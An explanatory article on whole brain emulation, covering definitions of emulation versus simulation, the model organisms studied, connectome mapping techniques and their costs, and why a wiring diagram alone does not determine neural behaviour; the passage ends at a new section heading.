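# Whole brain emulation as a route to understanding intelligence and to safe advanced AI

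## What is whole brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modelling a particular brain on a computer, reproducing its internal workings closely enough that the model behaves as the brain does, and for the same reasons. Science-fiction writers usually call it "uploading". Most of the research is on very small animals (a millimetre-long worm, the fruit fly and the larva of a fish), and human emulation remains a distant aim.

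A brain works mainly through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and when enough of them arrive close together, it sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Neurons pass signals to each other at contacts called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and experience strengthens some and weakens others. This lasting change, called plasticity, underlies learning. Chemicals such as dopamine also alter how whole circuits respond, a process called neuromodulation. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse.

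### The 2008 roadmap

The basic proposal of whole brain emulation is to scan the structure of one brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. Builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on whether anyone could ever copy a brain into software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, and researchers still use its vocabulary.

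The word "emulation" comes from computing. A laptop can run a game written for an old console if a program on the laptop reproduces, step by step, what the console's processor and memory would have done. In the roadmap's usage, a simulation only has to match a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of that behavior, down to a "suitable level" of detail.

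Sandberg and Bostrom make this exact in a footnote. Take a system with a state x, inputs I and outputs O, where a rule f moves the state forward and a read-out g turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X, rule F and read-out G simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as the system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling allows a number in a computer's memory to represent a voltage in a cell. A model that produces the right outputs only because of an ingenious read-out G is not an emulation.

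No brain model could meet a strict standard of matching the original exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would do something the original brain might have done, though perhaps not what it actually did.

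A "suitable level" is one that can be simulated without tracking the finer detail below it. A console emulator ignores the electrons in the console's transistors, because the logic of the machine does not depend on their individual motions. Physicists can likewise predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom. The roadmap's term for this is scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies keep disturbing large ones. Whole brain emulation is feasible only if brains have scale separation at some level above the atom.

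The roadmap lists eleven candidate levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was for levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track chemical concentrations inside parts of each cell. Two participants thought a coarser level would be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. The poll is weak evidence, and the question remains unsettled.

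Success also comes in degrees. The roadmap's scale begins with achievements that fall short of emulation, such as a complete scan. Next comes a model that produces generic brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, then one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of its species, then one recognisable as a particular individual. The roadmap names three criteria at the top of the scale but sets them aside: that the emulation can fill a person's social role, has conscious experience, and is the same person.

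### The diary

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long survey, is the closest thing to a successor to the roadmap. It keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) trained on one person's diary. One of the survey's five authors, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems, a company in the field.

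Suppose someone trains a language model to predict the sentences in a diary that a woman has kept for thirty years. The model can then write new entries in her style, with her opinions, that might fool her friends. If asked about a childhood summer she never wrote about, it produces a likely continuation with invented details, such as a lake or a cousin. An emulation of her brain would contain any physical trace the summer left in her synapses. It would recall the summer through that trace or report that it remembers nothing.

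A better model would not fix this, because a diary contains far less information than the brain of the woman who wrote it. A great many people with different brains and childhoods could have written the same pages, so no amount of training on those pages can determine which brain was hers. A cautious developer could teach the model to answer "I don't remember" whenever the diary doesn't cover something, but the model would then be wrong about everything she remembers and never wrote down.

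Some writers define emulation by behaviour alone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. A good enough simulation would satisfy that definition. Under the causal definition, no conversation with a program, however long, can establish whether it is an emulation, because the evidence has to include what happens inside the program.

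### What counts as a minimal emulation

To make the distinction usable, Zanichelli and colleagues introduce the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least that a model must have before they will call it an emulation at all. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives the criteria as follows:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains its wiring. Random connections or statistical guesses will not do.
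- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its units are at least point neurons, simplified neurons with no spatial structure that add up their inputs and fire when the sum crosses a threshold.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, so a model that updates only every few hundred milliseconds fails.

This list omits plasticity, neuromodulation and a body. An emulation with frozen weights, which cannot learn because its synapses never change, could meet it. Schons, the survey's lead author, sets a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. It requires neurons modelled in several compartments, non-neural cells, the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulatory systems and a virtual body. The list also fits the worm *C. elegans* poorly, since only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to spike. Its motor neurons, for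 example, seem to rely on smoothly varying voltages.

The published report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the website now sets the threshold at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Both thresholds are conventions, and how many neurons a model can omit depends on the size of the brain. At 90%, a worm model can lack about 30 neurons, while a human model can lack 8.6 billion, more than the number in a hundred mouse brains. The rule does not specify which neurons can be missing.

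A model can meet the criteria for a minimal brain emulation and still be inaccurate. It could have every neuron and synapse in the right place, but get the strength of half the synapses wrong and behave nothing like the animal. Accuracy is measured separately by how closely the model's predictions match recordings that its builders did not use to tune it, how it responds when they silence or excite chosen neurons, and what it does when it controls a body. The field has no standard set of these tests yet.

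### The three capabilities

Building an emulation takes three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and modelling the brain together with a body.

Researchers must record neural activity in the living animal before they map its brain, because mapping destroys the brain. To record activity, they insert electrodes, or they make neurons produce a fluorescent indicator that brightens with activity and film them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, to see which neurons affect which others. To map the brain, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. Software then traces each neuron from one image to the next.

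Modellers take the network's layout from the map. The map shows that neuron A connects to neuron B but only partly shows how strongly and quickly B responds, so modellers use some of the recordings to help estimate those values. They hold back other recordings to test the finished model. The model controls a simulated or robotic body, whose movements change the sensory input the model receives. Where the model and the animal differ, modellers learn what to measure next.

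In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed a different set of three capabilities: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. They did not list recording from the living brain separately. It is now treated as its own capability because a scan leaves so much undetermined. But researchers do not expect to record from every neuron of a mammal in the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals, where both can be measured, and then apply those rules to the maps of larger brains.

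### Five nervous systems

Most of the work concerns five species. The figures below are those of the report's website.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*, adult) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Zebrafish (larva, 5–7 days old) | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse (adult) | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human (adult) | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

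Neuron counts are more reliable for small brains. Anatomists have counted the worm's neurons one by one, and sources give the total as either 300 or 302. For the fly, *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 139,255 neurons in one version of FlyWire, a reconstruction of a single female's brain.

The well-known human figure rests on weak evidence. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, implies an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. An error of a quarter in the human count hardly matters for planning, because the mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly, and the human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. Those differences between species matter a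 great deal, since Schons estimates that mapping costs about $100 a neuron even in small animals.

### What emulation is not

Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. *Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper, describes proposed chips that compute with gradients of ions, as neurons do. It also describes an organic device that researchers joined to living dopamine cells to form a hybrid synapse capable of plasticity. Neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation overlap in practice. The 2008 roadmap predicted that partial results from emulation research would feed into neuromorphic engineering, and this prediction comes up again in the dispute over safety.

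Present language models are further from emulation. Their "neural networks" have little in common with brain tissue beyond the name. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce errors in predicting text, whereas an emulation takes its wiring from measurements of an actual brain. Schons's guide of October 2025 calls language models successful brain simulations. But in January 2026, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he wrote that they are not brain simulators, because they reach similar results by a different design, as an aeroplane flies without feathers or muscles. The definitions may resolve this, because a simulation needs a target whose outputs it matches. The diary model's target is the diarist, but a general model trained on text from millions of people has no single brain as its target.

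### Why people want it

The reason for building an emulation affects how much detail it needs. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes the research, says the goal determines both the resolution of the data and the tests of success.

Many neuroscientists want to emulate brains to learn how they work. An accurate model would let them watch circuits produce perception, memory and decisions under full experimental control, and alter one connection at a time, which is impossible in a living animal. But this might not amount to understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that someone could know every part of a brain and how the parts interact without seeing how they produce intelligence.

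Clinicians hope to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness on a model before trying them on patients. Schons thinks emulations could help show which neurons or brain areas a treatment should target, but he does not expect them to replace drug trials, just as computer models of aircraft have not replaced wind tunnels.

Some people hope emulation will let them survive death. The roadmap mentions back-up copies and "digital immortality" as possibilities if the philosophical worries about identity can be answered. This aim requires the top level of the 2008 scale, where the emulation is a continuation of the original person, and no known experiment would confirm that an emulation had reached that level. The roadmap also mentions an economic motive, since employers could copy a worker who was a working emulation of a skilled person.

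The last hope concerns artificial intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people expect an AI with a brain-like architecture to be easier to align with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sets out to assess another version of the hope, that emulation could multiply the thinking of trusted humans during a critical period. Schons was first drawn to the subject because he thought AI systems might act more in line with human values if developers could give them thought and behaviour taken directly from human brains. By January 2026, as he wrote for Asimov Press, the speed of AI development had made him less certain of this.

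## How is a brain's wiring mapped, and what would it cost?

Researchers have produced complete connectomes of worms and flies, and partial maps of small pieces of mouse and human cortex, by fixing, slicing and imaging the tissue and then tracing the neurons. They also have to align the images, correct tracing errors and label the result before a map is usable. The steps are much the same for larger brains, but the cost grows with the volume of tissue.

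### From tissue to wiring diagram

As they kill the animal, technicians pump preservatives through its brain so that the tissue keeps its structure. For electron microscopy, they also soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which bind to cell membranes and give each cell a dark outline. They cut larger brains into slabs about a millimetre thick, partly because the chemicals diffuse slowly and partly so that several machines can share the work. Zanichelli and colleagues note that clean cuts become harder as brains get bigger.

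The thinnest parts of the wiring determine how sharp the images must be. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (nm) wide, but the narrowest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nm across. To trace these axons, mappers need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nm on a side. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nm apart.

Electron microscopists image brain tissue in two main ways. They either cut it into sections 30 to 100 nm thick and send a beam through each one, or image the surface of a block, remove a thin layer and image the surface underneath. An ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nm, which makes the images equally sharp in all three dimensions. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side.

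Software then aligns each image with its neighbours. A millimetre of axon, imaged in 20 nm steps, runs through 50,000 images, and a bad alignment at any of them can break the trace. The best published software leaves about 0.06% of image pairs misaligned, which could mean up to thirty bad alignments along that millimetre.

Once the images are aligned, other software assigns each voxel to a cell. A widely used type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outward until it reaches the membrane. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges pieces of different neurons. Proofreaders look for these split and merge errors on screen and correct them by hand.

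The last step is annotation. Software marks the synapses, and specialists sort the neurons into types. In its simplest form, the result is a table of numbers. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes the fly's table as a grid of about 139,000 rows and columns, where each entry gives the strength of the connection between two neurons. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons never touch.

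### Electron beams or swollen tissue

Electron microscopes show shapes in great detail but very little chemistry. Two synapses can look alike in an electron micrograph but carry different receptor proteins, which affect how the receiving neuron responds. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, gives up some sharpness to recover this information. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, pulling the tissue's molecules apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, two features 20 nm apart end up 320 nm apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to separate them.

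LICONN, a method published in 2025, was an early proof that expanded tissue can support a dense map, in which mappers trace every neuron in the volume. Its developers expanded pieces of mouse cortex and hippocampus about 16-fold, stained nearly all the protein in them, and imaged them with a standard confocal microscope. They then borrowed a procedure from electron microscopy, tracing the neurons with flood-filling networks and proofreading the result. Zanichelli and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the best electron microscopy.

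The LICONN team could also label chosen proteins in the same tissue. Their labels distinguished excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and a label for the protein connexin-43 revealed gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between cells that electron microscopists often miss. Connexin-43 occurs mainly in support cells called astrocytes, so finding gap junctions between neurons would require other labels. The team then trained a neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and it did well on images it had not been trained on. If such predictions hold up across brain regions, mappers could skip some rounds of staining.

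But LICONN is slow. The table compares it with multi-beam electron microscopy and with ExA-SPIM, a fast light microscope for large expanded samples, using figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | LICONN | ExA-SPIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | under 10 nm within a slice | about 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | about 250 nm across, 750 nm in depth |
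| Million voxels per second | 100–200 sustained | 17 | 946 |
| Can identify proteins | barely | yes | yes, through coloured labels |
| Sharp enough to trace every neuron | yes | yes | no |
| Price of the microscope | $0.5–10 million | far less, since a standard confocal will do | $175,000–250,000 |

The speeds in the table are not fully comparable. A 91-beam electron microscope reaches 3,600 million voxels per second in bursts, but averages only 3 to 6% of that over a year because its operators need time to change samples and repair faults. The figures for the light microscopes come from short runs.

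X-rays are another option. They penetrate thick tissue, so the tissue needs fewer cuts, and one group has used them to resolve individual synapses. But the method requires time at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and nobody has reached that resolution across a large volume.

### Proofreading

Most of the cost of mapping connectomes has been human labour. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation developing an alternative to that labour, estimates that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost for a mammalian brain. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, reports that proofreading usually takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. The mouse figure is for pyramidal cells, whose long, fine, branching axons are among the hardest structures to trace. Outsourced proofreaders cost $10 an hour,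 so 40 hours of work costs $400 per neuron, and customers of reconstruction services can pay $500 to $1,000.

In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing system designed to reduce this cost. Older software joins fragments based mainly on the small region where they meet, so it can build a neuron with an impossible shape. PATHFINDER generates many possible ways of assembling the fragments, and a separate network with a wider field of view scores each one on branching, curvature and proportions. The system then discards joins that score badly. Google trained the network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked.

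PATHFINDER's developers report in a preprint that a proofreader can cover 84 times as much tissue with it as before. They measured this on high-quality images from one type of electron microscope. Missing sections and other flaws cause much of the manual work, so the gain may well be smaller on lower-quality data. Independent teams still need to test PATHFINDER on other tissue.

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 distinctive proteins into the living brain. Each neuron takes up a random subset of the genes and fills with the matching proteins. After death, technicians expand the tissue five-fold and stain for the proteins a few at a time, which gives each neuron a combination of colours that serves as its barcode. If a slice is missing or an axon is lost in a blur, software can look for the same barcode on the other side of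 the gap. In a test on about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did and let the software match fragments hundreds of micrometres apart.

Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸ combinations, or about 262,000. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, so even if the barcodes were spread evenly, about 270 neurons would share each one. Neurons that share a barcode mostly lie far apart, which makes them easier to distinguish, and more proteins would give more combinations. Delivery is a harder problem, because the best virus for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons must also make the proteins while they are alive, so researchers could barcode a donated human brain only if they had treated the donor before death.

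### What has been mapped

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced its 300 or so neurons by hand and combined images from several worms. Mapping each neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money. Other teams have since mapped about ten more worms, of both sexes and at several ages.

The next adult brain to be mapped completely was a female fly's, nearly forty years later. The FlyWire consortium published this map, the source of the neuron count given earlier, in 2024. It doesn't include the nerve cord, which is roughly the counterpart of our spinal cord. The cord contains many of the circuits that move a fly's legs and wings, so a modeller who wants to connect the brain to a body needs a map of the cord as well.

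Two maps now cover the whole central nervous system of an adult fruit fly. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published the female map in June 2026, and AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) presents it as the first of its kind. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September, maps the male. Its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), had already reported 166,691 neurons, all proofread, in 11,691 types, and compared the male brain with a female one, synapse by synapse.

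The team imaged the male fly with an ion-beam electron microscope at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia. Google segmented the images, and specialists at Janelia and in Cambridge proofread the segmentation. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took 44 person-years of work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, in line with Schons's figure. Tracing a fly neuron entirely by hand used to take around 11 hours.

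Mapping of the zebrafish larva's brain is nearly as advanced. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains at synaptic resolution. The most ambitious project, run by Harvard, Janelia and Google, recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed behavioural tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. This matters for emulation because modellers can compare the wiring and activity of a single animal. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and in January 2026 Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the connectome that year. In September, Google's *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) called the male fly map the largest brain map to date and described the work on fish and mice as ongoing.

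For the mouse, the main dataset is MICrONS, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex published in 2025. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons as the mouse watched videos, then imaged the tissue, producing more than a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) of data. The block contains an estimated 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons, so the map is excellent for a few neurons but rough for the rest.

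Larger mouse projects are under way. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme, and two of its teams are each aiming to map about 10 mm³, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Changes in the agency's priorities in 2025 apparently disrupted one team's funding, although its technical work seems to have continued. In Britain, a 2024 grant described in Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* supports work on complete vertebrate connectomes, with the mouse as a later target.

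The human equivalent is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex removed from a patient during epilepsy surgery. Researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of it in 2024. The sample is less than a millionth of a human brain, but it contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million detected synapses, and its data takes up 1.4 petabytes. Expert reviewers spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells.

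### The price of a mouse

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, published a report on what it would take to map a whole mouse connectome. According to Schons's essay for Asimov Press, the report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome estimated that proofreading would require around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time.

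Schons himself now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. He credits expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER with the change.

Proofreading accounts for much of the gap. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's $7–21 billion would fall to between $83 million and $250 million. The system's reported speed supports a similar figure. Schons puts it at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, and a mouse brain has about 500 billion cubic micrometres. If these are hours of a proofreader's time, the whole brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, and cost $74 million at $10 an hour.

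The cost of proofreading also depends on wages. Wellcome's figures work out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, while an outsourced proofreader paid $10 an hour costs about $20,000 a year. If the cheaper workers were as fast and accurate, hiring them would cut Wellcome's proofreading bill by well over half, even without new software.

But cheap proofreading alone cannot bring the total down to $100 million, because imaging costs two or three times that by Wellcome's figures. E11 Bio, adapting the same report, also lists $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images, a cost that Schons's summary omits. Even if proofreading were free, mapping a mouse brain would still cost about $1 billion on the 2023 figures.

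So the $100 million estimate depends on a steep fall in the cost of imaging and computing as well. Cheap light microscopes could provide part of that fall, and two years of progress in software and chips could perhaps provide some more. Nobody has combined these advances, though. PATHFINDER's published gain was measured on electron microscope images, PRISM's was measured on tissue expanded five-fold, and LICONN's sharpness comes from tissue expanded 16-fold. Tracing methods from electron microscopy could be reused for LICONN, which suggests that PATHFINDER might transfer as well.

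Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons gives more cautious estimates of the "low hundreds of millions" for a first mouse and tens of millions for each later one, assuming that software does nearly all the proofreading. The first mouse costs more because its total includes the microscopes. That higher figure looks easier to defend, though it also depends on segmentation becoming much cheaper than it was in 2023.

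Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would mean cutting the cost per neuron from about $100, the current figure for small animals, to about $1.40. Wellcome's plan allowed about five years for imaging alone, so to finish the whole project in five years, Schons's team would have to proofread while imaging was still under way or image much faster.

### From a mouse to a human

Collins, Huffman and Koene's *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts a mouse brain at around 500 mm³ and a human brain at about 1.2 million mm³, which is 2,400 times as much. The storage arithmetic follows from the volume. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels that are 10 nm on a side, so:

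- Mouse: 500 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. At two bytes each, that is one exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes).
- Human: 1.2 million × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, or about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10²¹ bytes).

A raw scan of a human brain would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, which one forecast put at around 16 zettabytes. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the later tracing, and that ratio would shrink the scan to a manageable 19 exabytes or so, plus backups. Coarser voxels would also save storage, because the number needed falls with the cube of their width. A scan at 25 nm needs about a sixteenth as many voxels as one at 10 nm, but it may lose the thinnest axons.

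Microscope time is a bigger obstacle. A 91-beam electron microscope that sustains 200 million voxels per second would take 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to image a mouse brain. Twenty of them could finish in four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

Even that is optimistic, since 200 million is the top of the sustained range. At 100 million, the human figure doubles. Scaling up from a current 10 mm³ project, Zanichelli and colleagues separately estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years. That is 200 to 250 microscope-years, which scales to about half a million for a human brain.

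To finish 190,000 microscope-years of work in five years, a project would need 38,000 microscopes. At $0.5–10 million each, they would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion, and maintenance would add a similar sum. Only a handful of laboratories own several of these microscopes today.

Expansion microscopy looks worse at the speed demonstrated with LICONN, but a faster microscope could change that. LICONN's developers took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 mm³ with a standard microscope that wasn't designed for speed. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would cover about 1.35 mm³ a year, and a human brain would take almost 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM collects voxels 56 times as fast (946 million a second against 17 million). If it could image LICONN's tissue at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At ExA-SPIM's present price, 16,000 microscopes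 could finish in a year for $2.8–4 billion, or 3,200 could finish in five years for $560–800 million.

Nobody has demonstrated that combination. ExA-SPIM's developers reached their speed at a resolution of 250 nm across and 750 nm in depth, in tissue expanded four-fold, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. With 16-fold expansion, the same optics would still resolve only about 60 nm across and 190 nm in depth, roughly three to four times too coarse to meet LICONN's standard. The developers are working on a new lens, but they expect it to resolve 50–150 nm. A sharper lens usually images a smaller area at a time, which slows the work. Expansion also dilutes the dye, so each voxel gives off less light and may need a longer exposure.

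Handling the tissue could be as difficult. A 16-fold expansion multiplies volume by about 4,100, so a brain of 1.2 litres would become nearly 5,000 litres of soft gel. Technicians would have to process it in perhaps a million or more pieces without losing the axons that cross from one piece to the next. LICONN's chemistry has been shown to work on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The calculation above also leaves no time for breakdowns or for changing samples.

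Imaging a whole human brain is much easier at lower resolution. SYNAPSE, a consortium of about ten synchrotrons, plans to map one with X-rays at 300 nm and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single beamline could image a human brain in a little over two years. However, a 300 nm voxel has 27,000 times the volume of a 10 nm voxel, so the map will show cells and long-distance fibre tracts but no synapses.

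Proofreading would also have to improve further. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours of checking, or nearly nine million person-years. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost close to $180 billion. A human project would need software that almost never made errors, whereas a mouse project could pay people to correct the last ones.

Schons multiplies his mouse figures by a thousand to estimate that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. For a human map to cost around $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. All these figures are based on a single pass through the microscope. A microscope can distinguish only a few coloured labels at a time, so mapping many proteins requires washing the tissue, staining it again and reimaging it. Each further pass at full resolution would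 add as much as another 16,000 microscope-years, so the cost of a useful map depends on how many molecules a modeller needs to know about.

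## Is a wiring diagram enough to make a working brain?

A wiring diagram is not enough on its own. Researchers have had one for the worm C. elegans since 1986, and nobody has used it to build a model that does everything the worm does. Researchers disagree about how much modellers must add, and whether they can infer the additions from the map or have to measure them in living animals. The neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated this at Columbia University in 2012. According to The Transmitter, Seung argued that a complete map could reveal the brain's computations. Movshon replied that someone who knew every connection still wouldn't understand how the brain turns electrical signals into behaviour. Experiments since then have given some support to both views.

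### What the wiring leaves out

An electron micrograph shows that neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, but it doesn't directly show whether the synapse excites or inhibits B. Modellers usually use software to predict which transmitter A releases, then infer the synapse's effect from that. *Connectomes*, a review published in September 2026, points out that any errors in the predictions carry over into the simulation.

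Even a correct guess about which transmitter a neuron uses can mislead about whether it excites or inhibits its partner. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worm neuron called AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate but instead excites it by releasing a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. Some neurons in the mammalian retina release both an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter.

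The strength of the connection between two neurons is also uncertain. Modellers commonly count the synapses and assume that ten are twice as strong as five, but the true relationship is probably not linear.

Ion channels are proteins in the cell membrane that let charged atoms in and out. They determine how a neuron turns its input into spikes, so two cells of the same shape can behave quite differently if they have different channels. Electron microscopists cannot see which channels a neuron has, and they often miss gap junctions, which are electrical synapses. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crabs and lobsters, told The Transmitter that a model built only from chemical synapses will lack many parallel pathways.

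Many neuromodulators drift between cells without passing through a synapse, so a wiring diagram doesn't show which cells they reach. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also affect signalling, for instance by clearing transmitter away. Zanichelli and colleagues list both among the features whose importance for emulation is unknown. The diagram also records a single moment, so it doesn't show how any synapse will change with experience.

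### Same wiring, different output

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest model neurons in common use, shows how much these missing values matter. It is a point neuron whose voltage V follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

V_rest is the voltage at which the cell settles without incoming current. I(t) is that current, and R is the cell's resistance, which determines how far a given current moves the voltage. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to V_rest. The connectome helps only with I(t), by showing which other neurons can send current to this one.

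Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B and fires 100 times a second, so a pulse reaches B every 10 milliseconds. Each pulse raises B's voltage by 5 millivolts (mV), and B fires when its voltage reaches 10 mV above rest.

If τ is 20 ms, B keeps about 61% of its raised voltage from one pulse to the next (e^−0.5). Its voltage reaches 5, 8.0, 9.9 and 11.0 mV above rest after the first four pulses. The fourth pulse takes it past the threshold, and B fires and resets, repeating this cycle 25 times a second. If τ is 10 ms, B keeps only 37%, so its voltage levels off at about 7.9 mV above rest and it never fires. The wiring is identical in both cases, and both time constants are ordinary for real neurons.

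Larger models show the same effect. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) studied a model of two neurons that inhibit each other and help time a leech's heartbeat. They varied eight parameters in every combination, which gave over ten million versions of the same circuit. Some versions were silent, some spiked, and others showed one of eight further kinds of activity.

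### Recording the missing values

Electron micrographs don't show τ, so modellers adjust such values until the model matches recordings from living neurons. The most complete recordings come from calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent indicator that responds to calcium entering active neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings from a single animal cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million cortical neurons at once, or 1 to 2% of the neurons in the brain.

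Calcium imaging typically produces 1 to 30 readings a second, which is usually too slow to show individual spikes. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, scanned a larval zebrafish's brain once every 914 ms. Neuron B, firing 25 times a second, would spike about 23 times between scans. Calcium is also only a proxy for voltage, the quantity in the equation.

Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but they record only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons along the probe's path. Voltage imaging may eventually combine this precision with wider coverage, because its indicators respond directly to voltage. Researchers have used it on tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish at speeds close to those of spikes, though only for short periods.

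Most large recordings also require the animal's head to be held still, which prevents much of its normal behaviour. The recordings last minutes or hours, at most about a hundredth of the animal's life. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that modulate neurons. No one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal.

Recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons recorded and the recording speed. But nobody can yet record a whole mammalian brain, because researchers recording activity have to get all their readings from a living animal without harming it, while those mapping the wiring can keep fixed tissue and image it for years.

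### Why watching is not enough

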